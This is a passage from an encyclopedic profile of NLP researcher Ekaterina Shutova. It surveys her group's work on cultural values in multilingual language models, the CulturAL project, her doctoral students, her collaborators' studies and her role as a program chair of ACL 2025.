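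The results give little support for the idea that the model picks up Russian values from Russian text. Only 14% of the changes were specific to one fine-tuning language. The amount of text mattered more than its language or source, and answers in Farsi changed the most whatever text the model was fine-tuned on. When two fine-tuning languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other, so the content of the sentences was probably not the main cause.

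Choenni and colleagues report that the changes mostly brought the model closer to human answers, but their results are less encouraging when each language is compared with its own country. After fine-tuning on the Bible, answers in German moved closer to the German survey results, but even closer to the Serbian ones. Answers in Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese moved away from those of Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, and the same happened with the Quran. Correlations with the survey stayed low throughout. Fine-tuning on several languages together preserved the differences between countries better than fine-tuning on one.

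Putting examples in the prompt can adjust a model's answers with fewer resources. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2024) placed five other survey questions before each test question, each with the majority answer from the relevant country. When Llama3-8B was tested in English, its answers differed from American answers at least some of the time on 117 of the 237 questions, and the examples improved its answers on 73% of those. The method also helped in other languages, to varying degrees.

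The examples worked best when they shared words with the test question. Choenni and Shutova hoped that the examples would evoke a whole cultural profile, but the model may just be continuing a pattern, as induction heads do. Given "Family is important", for instance, it may give the same answer about friends. Either process would improve the answer, but only evoking a cultural profile would help much with questions unlike those in the survey.

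### Pictures as cultural cues

In *Beyond Words*, Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a picture could replace the name of a country. They gave three LLaVA models survey questions with either an instruction to answer as someone from a particular country, such as Nigeria, or a picture of that country's food, clothing or buildings. They compared the distribution of each model's answers with that of the survey responses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

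On average, the pictures made little difference, never changing the score by more than 0.03 across ten countries and three model sizes. This may be because the researchers chose pictures from which LLaVA could identify the country, so showing a picture was much like naming the country. Changes on individual topics could be large. For China, pictures improved the smallest model's match on social values by 43.7% and worsened it on gender and LGBTQ questions by 30.9%. The largest model did not have a better average match than the middle-sized one for any country.

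Yadav and colleagues had only a small set of pictures, so their results for single topics are less certain. *ValueGround* (2026), which describes their study as the closest to its own, reverses their design by keeping the country and the question in words and turning the possible answers into pairs of pictures that differ as little as possible.

### What a survey can measure

Choenni and colleagues, who use survey-based tests themselves, point out that a language is not a culture and that a country doesn't have a single set of values, especially if many of its people have come from elsewhere. The gap-filling format also loses information. The survey often offers a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, which the researchers reduce to two options. The self-alignment study uses only the majority answer as its target, so it treats a country split 51 to 49 the same as one that is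 nearly unanimous.

Choenni and Shutova sampled repeated answers at a model's normal settings, rather than turning off the randomness in its output to get a single reply, as many researchers do. They argue that ordinary users rarely turn it off.

Other critics question how far the findings apply. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale write in *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) that earlier work with the survey concentrated on individual models in English. They compared several families of models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and argue that a model skilled in a language does not necessarily represent its speakers' values fairly. Bagheri Nezhad reviewed more than 50 papers in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) and found that results also depend on the language of the prompt, whether the tests are translated, and who writes or checks the questions.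 A survey can still show that a model's answers differ from a population's, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a real conversation about marriage or religion.

### CulturAL

Shutova's current project, CulturAL, combines research on how language models share information across languages with research on their cultural values. It has a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council's 2024 round, worth about 2 million euros according to the University of Amsterdam (UvA). In her project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Shutova argues that language models serve only a handful of widely spoken languages and leave out more than 6,000 languages and dialects. She also writes that alignment research, which is meant to make models safe to use, has been "almost exclusively directed toward the English-speaking world". She calls the combined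 result a major inequity.

The claim about alignment is more convincing for methods of changing models' behaviour than for measuring their values. Researchers had already tested models' values in many languages, including Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, who covered 13. But the usual methods of changing behaviour need large sets of human judgements, which are expensive to collect for every language and culture.

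According to the ILLC's *Postdoctoral Researcher in Natural Language Processing*, a job advertisement from early 2026, the team will develop ways to transfer models to languages with little data. It plans to use few-shot learning, continual learning (adding new skills without losing old ones) and modular networks, in which different parts of a model do different jobs. It will also study how transfer between languages works inside the models. For pluralistic alignment, which allows for the values of different groups, the team will extend two common methods. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred.

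A difficult question for the project is whose values a model should follow. Yadav and colleagues cite a survey finding that people in Arab cultures often see men as better political leaders than women, while Americans generally disagree. A model that matched the majority in each place would repeat the view that men are better leaders to the women it disadvantages. CulturAL aims to fit models to different cultures and make them safe for their users, but these aims may conflict in a case like this. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova left open the question of whose values to follow in 2024 and called for researchers from several disciplines to work on it.

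The ILLC described CulturAL as new in its advertisement for the three-year post and gave 1 September 2026 as the preferred starting date, so most of the project's results are likely to come after 2026.

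## Her research group, students, collaborators and service to the field

Shutova leads her own research group, the Amsterdam Natural Language Understanding Lab, which advertised the CulturAL post. She also leads the ILLC's research unit for NLP, which includes her lab and the groups of other senior researchers. Amsterdam NLP, despite the similar name, is a wider community that extends to a second university.

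### The lab, the unit and Amsterdam NLP

In her entry in the University of Amsterdam's *Natural Language Processing*, a collection of research profiles, Shutova writes that her lab works with companies such as Google, Facebook and Deloitte, and mentions hate speech and misinformation as practical applications of her work. The entry is probably several years old, since Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. A biography in HiTZ's *Cross-lingual information sharing in multilingual language models* (2025) names her as head of both the lab and the unit. It was written for a talk in the Basque Country that was later cancelled.

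The unit is much larger than one professor's group. Besides Shutova and her deputy, Jelle Zuidema, a staff list that the ILLC compiled before autumn 2025 includes 23 senior staff and 30 PhD candidates. Many of the candidates work with supervisors other than Shutova. Evgenia Ilia, for example, studies uncertainty in language models with Wilker Aziz and Raquel Fernández. The unit's subjects range from machine translation and dialogue to the digital humanities, which use computers to study history, philosophy and culture. The ILLC also mentions sign language translation and regular collaboration with the university's psychologists and computer vision researchers.

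As a unit leader, Shutova sits on the ILLC's larger management team with the institute's directors, its manager and the head of the master's programme in logic. Two members of her unit, Fernández and Khalil Sima'an, are vice-directors of the institute, so her job seems to be more about coordinating colleagues, some of them senior to her, than directing their research.

The units are fairly new. In the ILLC's *Research evaluation 2018-2023*, outside evaluators considered the reorganisation that created them a success, but thought the ILLC might still have to adjust them for balance and cohesion. The ILLC now has seven units instead of six. By March 2026 it had dropped the digital humanities from the name of Shutova's unit, calling it simply "natural language processing", though the organisers of its *Computational Linguistics Seminar* were still using the old name that autumn. At least one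 PhD candidate from the old unit, Jan Bakker, has moved to another, abbreviated as AIC&S, so Shutova's unit may have shrunk. Shutova and Zuidema have led the unit under both names.

In autumn 2026, the unit was also hiring someone to work on alignment, AI for science and large reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (ILLC, *Assistant Professor of Natural Language Processing*).

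Amsterdam NLP's website covers papers and events from across the city, such as a January 2023 discussion of what ChatGPT would mean for the university. According to the site, the city's NLP research is spread over two universities and several institutes, and the ILLC unit is the largest cluster. Shutova heads only that cluster.

### Doctoral students

A Dutch doctorate has a promotor, usually a full professor, who is formally responsible for it. Co-promotors often do much of the actual supervision. Shutova was a co-promotor of four theses defended in 2025 and 2026:

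| Candidate | Defence | Subject | Promotor | Other co-promotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochelle Choenni | 22 January 2025 | Many languages and cultures in one model | Robert van Rooij | Dan Garrette |
| Alina Leidinger | 29 September 2025 | Stereotypes, robustness and values in language models | Robert van Rooij | |
| Zhi Zhang | 3 October 2025 | Models that combine images and text | Raquel Fernández | |
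| Xiaoyu Tong | 3 July 2026 | Metaphor and humour | Rens Bod | Martha Lewis |

Her role was probably larger than her title of co-promotor suggests. In *Dissecting Incongruity*, Tong (2026) thanks Shutova and Lewis as supervisors and recalls that Shutova offered to supervise a doctorate two years before it began. Choenni likewise names only Shutova and Garrette, a researcher at Google, as supervisors, although the University of Amsterdam's *Meertaligheid en multiculturalisme* (2025) confirms that van Rooij was the promotor.

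Choenni worked with Shutova the longest. Shutova first supervised Choenni's master's thesis, on what multilingual models encode about the structure of languages. According to Amsterdam NLP, it won a best thesis award from Amsterdam Data Science. A Google fellowship supported Choenni's doctorate, and the doctoral thesis, *Multilinguality and multiculturalism* (2025), covers the work on shared languages and cultural values. Choenni is now a postdoc in the group of Ivan Titov, who also belonged to the ILLC unit. It is not clear where the other three went after their doctorates.

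Leidinger came to the ILLC with two degrees in mathematics. In *The language of prompting* (2023), Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova tested models of different sizes on prompts with the same meaning but different grammar or word choice. The results contradicted the common assumption that models do best with wording that resembles their training text. A prompt that worked well for one model or dataset also often worked poorly for another, so a ranking of models based on one prompt per task may partly reflect the wording. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

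In *Advancing Vision and Language Models through Commonsense Knowledge, Efficient Adaptation and Transparency*, Zhang (2025) addresses how to give these models outside knowledge. In a 2023 study, Zhang, Helen Yannakoudakis, Xiantong Zhen and Shutova worked on finding an object in a picture from a description that requires common sense. If someone asks for "the thing that keeps food cold", a program has to know what a fridge does as well as what it looks like. By adding commonsense facts to the object representations, they improved on the best earlier accuracy by 3.14 percentage points.

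Tong's thesis begins with MUNCH, the metaphor test, and goes on to humour, which also depends on things that don't fit together. In one of Tong's examples, a snake walks into a bar and the bartender asks how it managed that. To get the joke, a listener has to know that snakes have no feet and accept that the bartender treats one as a customer. Tong and colleagues marked up metaphors in 1,000 cartoons from *The New Yorker* and found that models struggled to combine the picture with the caption. *Dissecting incongruity* (2026) also compares cultures, using 25,600 ratings that Chinese, Mexican, Polish and American participants gave to 800 cartoons. What people found funny varied with their culture and with the use of metaphor. The ratings could later be used to test whether a model's judgements of humour fit a particular culture.

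*AI still struggles to get the joke* (2026), a University of Amsterdam news item about the thesis, reports that leading models often missed the meaning of the metaphors in MUNCH. But the models in the published MUNCH results were far from leading by 2026. The cartoon tests used newer models that can process images, so they are better evidence of what remained difficult.

Titov lists another doctoral student, Luan Fletcher, as jointly supervised with Shutova. Ivo Verhoeven is probably in her lab too. The ILLC's page *Ivo Verhoeven* lists the same misinformation project as Shutova's staff page, and Tong thanks Verhoeven for invitations to group lunches, but neither source names Verhoeven's supervisor. Pushkar Mishra, who was affiliated with Google DeepMind and Cambridge in 2025, has written papers with Shutova and Verhoeven, but joint papers alone don't show that Shutova supervised Mishra.

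### Collaborators

Shutova's earliest long-term collaborators were Simone Teufel and Anna Korhonen at Cambridge. Together they built the system that finds metaphors and rewrites them in literal language. That system learned from little data, which is also the theme of her work with Yannakoudakis.

In 2022 the two of them and several students published *Meta-Learning for Fast Cross-Lingual Adaptation in Dependency Parsing*. A dependency parser works out which word in a sentence each other word depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" both depend on "chased", as its subject and object. Training a parser normally takes thousands of sentences that experts have analysed by hand, which most languages don't have.

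Ordinary training looks for weights that work well on the training languages. Meta-learning looks for weights that will work well after a little practice on a new language. The team used a method called model-agnostic meta-learning, which repeats two steps:

θ′_i = θ − α ∇L(θ, A_i)

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L(θ′_i, B_i)

Here θ is the parser's starting weights, L is its error, and A_i and B_i are two small sets of sentences in language i. The numbers α and β control the size of each change to the weights. The first step trains a copy of the parser on A_i, which gives it the weights θ′_i. The second step tests each copy on B_i, which it was not trained on, and adjusts θ so that future copies will make fewer errors after the same training.

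The researchers trained the parser on a varied set of languages and then gave it a few sentences from languages it had not seen. Meta-learning combined with ordinary pre-training worked significantly better for many of these languages than standard training or transferring a parser from another language. Meta-learning is less central to the field now that large language models can pick up many tasks through in-context learning. Shutova's older university profile includes it among her interests, but her 2025 biography mentions only few-shot learning in general.

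Yannakoudakis and Shutova also worked with Verhoeven, Mishra and Rahel Beloch on detecting hate speech and misinformation. Some detectors, called community models, consider the network of users around a post as well as its text. They score very well in tests, yet harmful posts keep spreading. In a 2024 study, the team argued that the tests are part of the problem because they ignore how quickly content and networks change. They designed a harder test, in which a detector sees a few labelled examples in a small part of a network and must then handle unfamiliar topics or networks. Good results on the original network did not predict good results on this test, although detectors trained with meta-learning did better than standard ones. Even if stronger models score higher, they will still need to be tested on unfamiliar data.

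Van Rooij, the ILLC's scientific director, works on the logic of generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. In classical logic, new information never cancels a valid conclusion, but in everyday reasoning, which is nonmonotonic, it can. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, and will drop the assumption after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

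In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova tested seven language models on nonmonotonic reasoning. The models often handled exceptions much as people do, but they did not judge generics, such as "birds fly", consistently. Their judgement of "birds fly" could change after they read that owls fly, which supports it, or that lions have manes. The second change is the more serious failure, because no account of generics makes manes relevant to birds.

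Those seven models are now at least two years old, and their results may not hold for current ones. In an abstract for the ILLC seminar in October 2026, Cesare Spinoso-Di Piano reported that language models are worse than people at tracking beliefs that speakers imply without stating, especially in natural conversation. That task is related but different, so the finding does not show whether models have become more consistent about generics.

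Claire Stevenson, who studies how children learn to reason, worked with Shutova on the 2025 comparison of language models and children on verbal analogies. Some of the models came close to estimates of adult performance. In March 2026 Stevenson gave a talk at the ILLC titled "Learning to solve analogies: why do children excel where AI models fail?" She reported both similarities and important differences in how children and models learn to solve analogies. A model can match children on familiar word pairs and still do worse when association doesn't help, so the talk's title need not contradict the 2025 scores.

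*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a 2023 position paper that Shutova wrote with Simone Tedeschi, Roberto Navigli and nine others, makes a broader case for caution when comparing models with people. The benchmarks it discusses include SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The team argued that flaws in these benchmarks made the comparison unfair, and recommended ways to build fairer and more transparent ones. Models have improved enormously since then, and these two benchmarks are no longer very useful for evaluating the best of them. The argument still applies to newer benchmarks, because a model's lead over people means little if the human score is unreliable.

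The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2023, the field's main annual conference. Sapienza University of Rome's *ACL 2023 Outstanding Paper Award* (2023) lists all the authors, and Saarland University's *Two outstanding papers at ACL 2023* (2023) confirms the award. Shutova is an ELLIS scholar, a member of a European network of machine learning researchers.

### Service to the field

Shutova's early service was mostly in her specialism, metaphor. She helped organise the annual metaphor workshops from 2013 to 2016. From 2018 to 2020 she co-edited the proceedings of SemEval, a series in which teams test their systems on the same language tasks. In her 2015 review, she had found that metaphor research lacked shared tests of this kind.

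Her later roles cover the whole field. In 2022 she was demonstrations chair of EMNLP, another large NLP conference, responsible for the sessions where researchers show working software. According to the ILLC, which does not give starting dates, by late 2024 she was also an action editor of the journal *Computational Linguistics* and a senior action editor of ACL Rolling Review, a shared system that reviews papers for several conferences. An action editor finds reviewers for a paper and recommends a decision on it.

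Her largest role was as one of four program chairs of ACL 2025, held in Vienna from 27 July to 1 August. The others were Wanxiang Che, Joyce Nabende and Mohammad Taher Pilehvar. Navigli, her co-author on the 2023 position paper, was general chair. The program chairs describe the selection process in their introduction to the proceedings (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). Authors first submitted their work to ACL Rolling Review, where each paper received at least three reviews and a summary assessment from an area chair. They could then enter the paper for the conference. Senior area chairs made recommendations, and the program chairs made the final decisions.

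| Stage | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Submitted for review | 8,360 |
| Entered for the conference | 5,501 |
| Accepted for the main conference | 1,699 |
| Accepted for *Findings* | 1,392 |

*Findings* is a separate publication for good papers that don't get a place in the main conference. The main conference officially accepted 20.3% of all papers submitted for review, or about 31% of those that authors went on to enter. Many authors drop out after poor reviews, so the lower figure better reflects a paper's chances at the outset.

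The four program chairs could not read every paper, so much of their job was running the review system. They served as guest editors-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review for the main round and helped recruit its area chairs and 11,720 reviewers. They also picked 218 papers for talks, aiming for a good mix of subjects instead of simply taking the highest scores. The special theme was generalisation, one of Shutova's research interests. A separate committee chose the prizes.

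In the Association for Computational Linguistics' *ACL 2025 General Chair Report* (2025), Navigli counted 4,935 registered participants 25 days before the opening and expected the conference to be the largest in ACL's history. Shutova signed the program chairs' introduction with affiliations to both the University of Amsterdam and Stanford University. The list of organisers in the same volume gives only Amsterdam, and her connection with Stanford is unclear.
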